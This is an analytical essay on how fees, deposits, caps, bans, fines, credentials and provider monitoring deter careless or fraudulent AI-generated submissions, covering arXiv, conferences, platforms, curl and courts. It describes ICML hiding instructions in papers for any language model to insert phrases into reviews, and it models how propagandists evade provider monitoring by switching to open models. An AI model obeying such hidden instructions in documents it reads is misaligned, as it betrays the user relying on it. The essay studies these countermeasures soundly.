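However, spammers can use hijacked computers to solve the puzzles. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in 2004 that a puzzle hard enough to stop these spammers would also stop many legitimate senders. They compared the difficulty required with records from a large internet provider and found that a significant number of its honest customers could not have sent their normal volume of email. Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that the difficulty could depend on the sender's reputation, with easy puzzles for known senders and hard ones for strangers. This would let mailing lists keep running but make it harder for newcomers to send email.

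A refundable deposit can separate honest senders from careless and deceptive ones at a lower cost to the honest. In 2004, Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed that strangers post a bond with each message and that the recipient be allowed to keep it if the message wasted their time. A journal could similarly ask for $200 and keep it when a manuscript contains invented references or data. If it kept the deposit for 80% of submissions from paper mills and 2% of honest ones, the average cost per submission would be $160 for a mill and $4 for an honest author.

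How well a deposit works depends on how accurately the journal decides who should lose it. If the journal kept the money whenever it rejected a paper, most honest authors would lose theirs too. Poorer authors still have to find $200 in advance, and a paper mill that hides its fabrications well gets its money back.

### arXiv's new rules

The preprint server arXiv charges authors nothing, but within a year it has tried several other barriers to submission. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, about one for every four or five papers.

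Outsiders can now easily produce a submission. Data & Society reports that the son of Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. After a few prompts, the chatbot wrote an abstract and a complete paper with figures and references, then explained how to submit it to arXiv.

The first new rule, in October 2025, applied to computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025) explains that review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, must now pass peer review elsewhere before they are submitted to arXiv. 404 Media reports that arXiv made the change because AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write".

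The rule probably misses most AI-written papers. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Antoniak (2026) found that AI text was more common in review papers than in others, but that AI-generated papers of other kinds outnumbered AI-generated reviews by almost six to one. Even if the rule removed every generated review, it would remove only about one generated paper in seven. It also applies to reviews that people wrote carefully. The field of Computers and Society could lose half its papers.

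Until January 2026, first-time authors needed only an email address from a recognised institution to submit a paper to arXiv. Now an established author in their field has to endorse them, a change that Jones (2026) describes as a response to a rising number of fraudulent submissions. But in mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, newcomers are endorsed automatically if they have an institutional address and have already co-authored a paper on arXiv.

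That rule leaves out people without colleagues. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes asking arXiv for an accommodation because of a disability and being told "we cannot make exceptions". This is one person's account of a dispute, but the rule favours people who already know an arXiv author.

Endorsers also take over some of the checking. Monperrus, who argued that AI should do the reviewing, asks strangers for a full draft and runs it through an automated AI review before deciding whether to endorse them. Less conscientious endorsers can approve a friend's paper without reading it, and a paper mill that sells authorship could presumably sell endorsements too.

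### A one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for authors who submit a model's output without checking it. They lose access for a year, and after that their new papers must pass peer review before they can post them. The penalty requires indisputable evidence, such as an invented reference or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, argued that after such a find "we can't trust anything in the paper", 404 Media reports. The Next Web calls it the first formal penalty of this kind from a major preprint platform.

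arXiv's one-year ban makes authors bear a much larger share of the harm from their errors. Looking up 40 references at half a minute each takes 20 minutes. Suppose an unchecked paper has a 5% chance of containing an invented reference, arXiv catches a fifth of such papers, and a year without arXiv is as bad as losing 200 hours of work. An author who skips the check then loses two hours on average, six times as long as the check takes. Even if arXiv caught only one offender in 20, a calculating author would still look up the references.

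Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The ban won't deter authors who expect never to be caught or who don't know that models invent references. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that screening tools have a "short useful lifetime" because models evolve and users adapt. A careless author can also have a program confirm that every reference exists and leave the rest of the paper unread.

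arXiv's one-year ban can hurt careful people who trusted a careless colleague, because arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. It makes exceptions for people listed as authors without their consent, and it wouldn't suspend every member of a collaboration with thousands of authors. In that case, it leaves the main punishment to the collaboration and watches the submitter more closely. After the year, a suspended author typically needs three peer-reviewed papers to regain normal access.

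### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at a time. Boboris explains that the work of writing used to limit how fast anyone could produce independent papers. The cap replaces that limit with a formal one, as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

A cap discourages submissions as a fee does, but it affects rich and poor authors equally. With a limit of two papers a month, someone with ten thin papers has to choose two and delay the other eight. Rejected papers count towards the limit, as a Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) points out, so a bad submission uses up half a month's allowance. Dietterich, quoted in Gault (2026), says a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks.

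Submissions still rose in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but only 1% more per day, because October is a day longer. Submissions had doubled in two years, growing by about 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed growth slightly. One month is too little to tell, and the total does not show whether the papers got better.

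The cap is also easy to get round. It counts only the papers a person submits, not those they co-author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors can submit ten papers a month between them. Even a lone author can submit 24 papers a year, more than most careful researchers write.

A submission cap does not stop people who each send one careless paper. Zhao and colleagues found invented references spread thinly across many papers, and most of their authors could stay within such a cap. The people most likely to exceed it include honest authors who write quickly or submit on behalf of a large group.

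### Fees and penalties at conferences

In 2026 the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI-ECAI charged $100 for a paper if any of its authors had also put their name to another submission. The money was meant to support reviewers. The fee fell mainly on large groups, for which $100 split between five authors may be trivial. Groups could also avoid it by leaving off the name of a supervisor who had other submissions.

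Other conferences limit the number of papers per author. The computer vision conference CVPR set its limit at 25 in 2025, which affects very few people. A lower limit would affect more people, but a student could lose their only paper because a senior co-author had reached the maximum.

The machine learning conference ICML has tried a more precise penalty on careless reviewers. Some reviewers for its 2026 meeting agreed not to use language models. The organisers hid instructions in the submitted files for any language model to include certain phrases in its review. A person reading the paper wouldn't see the instructions, but a reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot would probably paste the phrases into the review. Many of these reviewers had also submitted papers, and the organisers rejected 497 papers linked to reviewers who had broken the agreement, about 2% of all submissions.

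A reviewer caught by the hidden-text test had saved perhaps four hours and lost a paper that may have taken months. Co-authors who had done nothing wrong lost their papers too. Few reviewers were falsely accused, because a person is very unlikely to use a randomly chosen pair of odd phrases by accident. But the test caught only reviewers who didn't notice the hidden text, and it will catch fewer now that reviewers know about it.

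### Limits and payment rules on platforms

Large platforms can stop a careless publisher from earning money even if they can't stop the publisher from generating text.

| Measure | Whom it mainly deters | Honest users who may lose | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's limit of three new titles a day | Sellers who upload hundreds of generated books at once | Publishers moving a large back catalogue | Several accounts, or 1,095 books a year from one |
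| Google's ban on mass-produced pages | Search spammers | Small sites that Google misjudges | New or reused web addresses |
| YouTube's conditions for payment | Makers of repetitive videos | New channels with small audiences | Bought channels, and small variations between videos |
| Exclusion from advertising exchanges | Content farms and other sites built for advertising | Small publishers that a blocklist wrongly includes | New addresses, or exchanges with laxer rules |

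Amazon introduced its limit of three self-published books a day in September 2023 and said then that it would affect very few publishers, which suggests the limit was meant to stop extreme cases. If each generated book earns $5, a publisher who releases three a day still earns more than $5,000 a year.

Google's rule, announced in March 2024, covers pages produced in bulk mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether or not AI wrote them. Google also banned buying expired web addresses to exploit their reputation. By Google's own measure, these rules and changes to its ranking system cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. An outside count found that Google had removed 837 of 49,345 monitored sites from its results. Together, the removed sites had been getting an estimated 20.7 million visits a month from search. At the earlier figure of 4 cents a visit, the average removed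 site would have lost roughly $1,000 a month.

Those owners lost money, but the ban has not prevented new farms. AutoBait used expired web addresses two years later, and Brown Brothers Media reached the top of Google News. The ranking changes also hurt some careful sites. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers by hand, reported in 2024 that it had lost 91% of its traffic from Google.

In 2018 YouTube began requiring channels to have 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing within a year to receive its main advertising payments. It later let channels qualify with a large audience for short videos instead. According to YouTube, 99% of the channels that lost payments in 2018 had earned less than $100 in the previous year. Most honest newcomers therefore lost little money, but a spammer could no longer collect a few dollars from each of a thousand channels.

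In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos do not qualify for payment. Later that year Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, looked at 15,000 of the most popular channels and found 278 that published only AI slop. It estimated that together they earned $117 million a year. Kapwing could not see which channels YouTube was paying, so the estimate does not show that the rule failed. A minimum audience requirement does not exclude such channels, though, because enough people watch them.

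Advertisers have better before-and-after figures for exclusion from exchanges. In 2023, the US association found that made-for-advertising sites received 21% of impressions and 15% of spending. After its report, several exchanges began to remove these sites and advertisers began to avoid them. In the association's 2024 benchmark, their average share of spending was about 6%. The advertisers in the two studies were not all the same, and those who volunteer for such a study probably watch their spending closely. Still, exclusion reduces income from every visit, so it matters to farms that do not care what readers think. The continued growth in slop sites suggests that many operators expect to recover the couple of dollars they spend on each page before anyone blocks them.

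### How curl's reports improved

The curl project used to pay people who found security flaws in its code. Between 2019 and January 2026 it paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. Reporters paid nothing to submit, so somebody who generated a report in ten minutes with a 1% chance of being right would earn about $11.50 on average.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in July 2025 that three or four people each spent half an hour, and sometimes much longer, checking every security report. About a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop, and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe real vulnerabilities, down from more than 15% in earlier years. At 5%, the team needed at least 30 hours of work to find one real vulnerability.

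Stenberg considered an entry fee but thought it too hostile for an open project and awkward to administer. Instead, curl stopped offering rewards for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. By April, he was reporting that the slop had disappeared. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities was back above 15%, and nearly all the good reports came from people using AI.

Two changes could explain this. Without a reward, careless reporters had less reason to send reports. Models had also become much better at finding flaws, so people who trusted them sent fewer false reports. If the missing reward were the main cause, curl should have received fewer reports than before, but it received more.

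The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, offers a rough comparison. Reports to its security team improved in the same way, although the team had no rewards to remove. (Google separately pays for some attacks on the kernel.) Willy Tarreau, a member of the team, wrote in spring 2026 that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to about ten a week, and that most of the increase was slop. He added that five to ten had arrived each day since the beginning of 2026, and that most of these were correct.

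Better models therefore probably explain most of the improvement at curl. Ending the rewards may still have helped in the first weeks or kept away some people who use weak models, but curl's figures can't separate the two effects because the policy changed so close to when the models improved. Honest independent researchers who lived on such rewards now have to look elsewhere, while security companies can afford to search curl for the publicity. Careless reporters still have something to gain, because credit for a published vulnerability is useful on a CV.

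### False citations in court

Courts can impose much larger penalties than arXiv or curl, and the person responsible for the error is usually easy to identify. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Later penalties have been larger. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated, and two law firms had to pay about $31,000 in another case in the state.

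Cases have multiplied anyway. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris who keeps a database of court decisions involving AI-invented material, said in 2025 that new cases had risen from about two a week before the spring to two or three a day by autumn. By April 2026 the total had passed 1,200, around 800 of them from US courts.

Judge Anna Manasco concluded in July 2025 that fines were not enough. If they worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to their licensing authorities. But the growth in cases does not prove that fines fail to deter. More people use AI for legal work every month, judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases, and Charlotin counts only incidents that a court noticed and wrote about. To test deterrence, researchers would need to compare the share of AI-assisted filings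 that contain invented material before and after lawyers learned of the penalties.

Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Looking up all the cases takes 20 minutes, or $100, while reading them takes five hours, or $1,500. If an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing an invented case, and the court has a 50% chance of noticing it, a $5,000 fine costs the lawyer an average of $250 per unchecked brief. A lawyer who makes this calculation will look up the cases but won't read them. The fine would then keep invented cases out of briefs, but not real cases that don't support the argument.

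A lawyer who still doesn't look up citations is probably not weighing the penalty against the effort. The lawyer who used ChatGPT in the New York case said he had not known it could make up decisions. He was a trusting user, and a larger fine does not deter someone who sees no risk. Courts could catch such users' mistakes by automatically checking every citation on the day of filing and sending back any filing that cites a nonexistent decision.

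More than half of Charlotin's cases involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't afford a lawyer. A chatbot may be their only legal help. A $10,000 fine would frighten away some who have a good case. Courts have often given them a warning instead, which is kinder but leaves the other side to pay for the time spent looking for decisions that do not exist.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

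Limits and bans are easy to evade if one person can open many accounts. Most platforms ask for a phone number, but some websites sell phone verification for fake accounts. Cambridge researchers reported in *Science* in December 2025 that the average price on these sites was 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in the UK, 26 cents in the US and $4.93 in Japan. The Argentine campaign aimed for 20 posts a day from each of 100 accounts. Verifying those accounts at the US price would cost $26.

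In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out a stricter alternative called personhood credentials. A government or other trusted issuer confirms that someone is a real person and gives them one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The website can recognise the same holder when they return, but two websites can't compare records to find out that they share a user. Someone could therefore stay anonymous and still be limited to one account on each website.

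People can sell or rent out their credentials. In 2023, sellers were reportedly charging about $30 for access to World ID, which scans people's irises to establish that they are unique. At that price, 100 accounts cost $3,000. If together they post 2,000 times a day for a year, the credentials add 0.4 cents to each post, compared with the 9.4 cents that a reviewed post cost in Musser's model. This would add little to the costs of a propagandist who keeps accounts for years. A spammer whose accounts last a day and send 1,000 messages each would pay 3 cents a message, far more than the pharmacy spam earned per message.

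A credential is more useful when it makes another penalty harder to evade. A paper mill whose owner loses access to arXiv can currently try again under a different name. If each person could have only one credential, the mill would have to recruit someone new each time, though it has many clients it could ask.

Credential requirements put some honest people at risk, including refugees without documents and dissidents who don't trust the issuer, however well the cryptography protects them. Some governments also distrust issuers. Kenya suspended World's registrations in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in 2024. A careless author with a valid credential can still post unchecked work.

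### Monitoring by model providers

A provider can also try to stop misuse by watching for suspicious requests and closing accounts. Musser estimated that replacing a closed account takes a propagandist's worker between half an hour and two hours, which costs about $6.84. If the only alternative is to write every post by hand, and 75% of the model's drafts are usable, the provider has to detect about 4% of drafts before the propagandist gives up on the model. At that rate, the worker would have to open a new account about every 25 drafts. Detection rates below 0.1% make almost no difference.

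An open model gives the propagandist another way out. Let B be the cost of replacing an account, λ the chance that a draft leads to a ban, p₁ the pass rate of the monitored model and p₂ that of the open one. The propagandist stays with the monitored model only if

λ × B < (w/(αL) + IC) × (p₁ − p₂)/p₂

The first bracket is the cost of generating and reviewing one draft, about 7 cents at the midpoints of Musser's ranges. If 75% of the monitored model's drafts are usable and 70% of the open model's are, the right-hand side is half a cent. About one ban per 1,350 drafts is then enough to make the propagandist switch to the open model. Detecting more misuse than that adds nothing to the propagandist's costs, because the propagandist has already stopped using the monitored model.

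Using the midpoint figures, the extra cost for a campaign of 10 million posts is about $67,000. Musser estimates it stays under $250,000 whenever the open model is about 90% as reliable as the monitored one, provided more than half of each model's drafts are usable. One simulation in the same paper gives a higher average of $740,000 for the example with 75% and 70%, which is still only about a quarter of the $3 million such a campaign saves by using a model.

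Monitoring is better at stopping small operations. To avoid it, an operation has to set up an open model and perhaps train it further for the task, which Musser assumes costs $600. If the monitored model is equally good and bans one draft in 1,000, that expense pays off only for campaigns above roughly 130,000 posts (plausible range 38,000 to 420,000). A lone scammer or a small firm might therefore put up with bans that a state would avoid. Setting up an open model has probably become easier since 2023, which would lower that threshold.

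Monitoring also burdens honest users. A researcher who studies propaganda may make the same requests as a propagandist, and a novelist may need to write a convincing fraudster. If a provider handles 100 million honest conversations a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, the users in 10,000 conversations a day have to explain themselves or lose access. A content farm's request for an article on tap water looks just like the newspaper editor's, so monitoring cannot tell them apart, however well it works.
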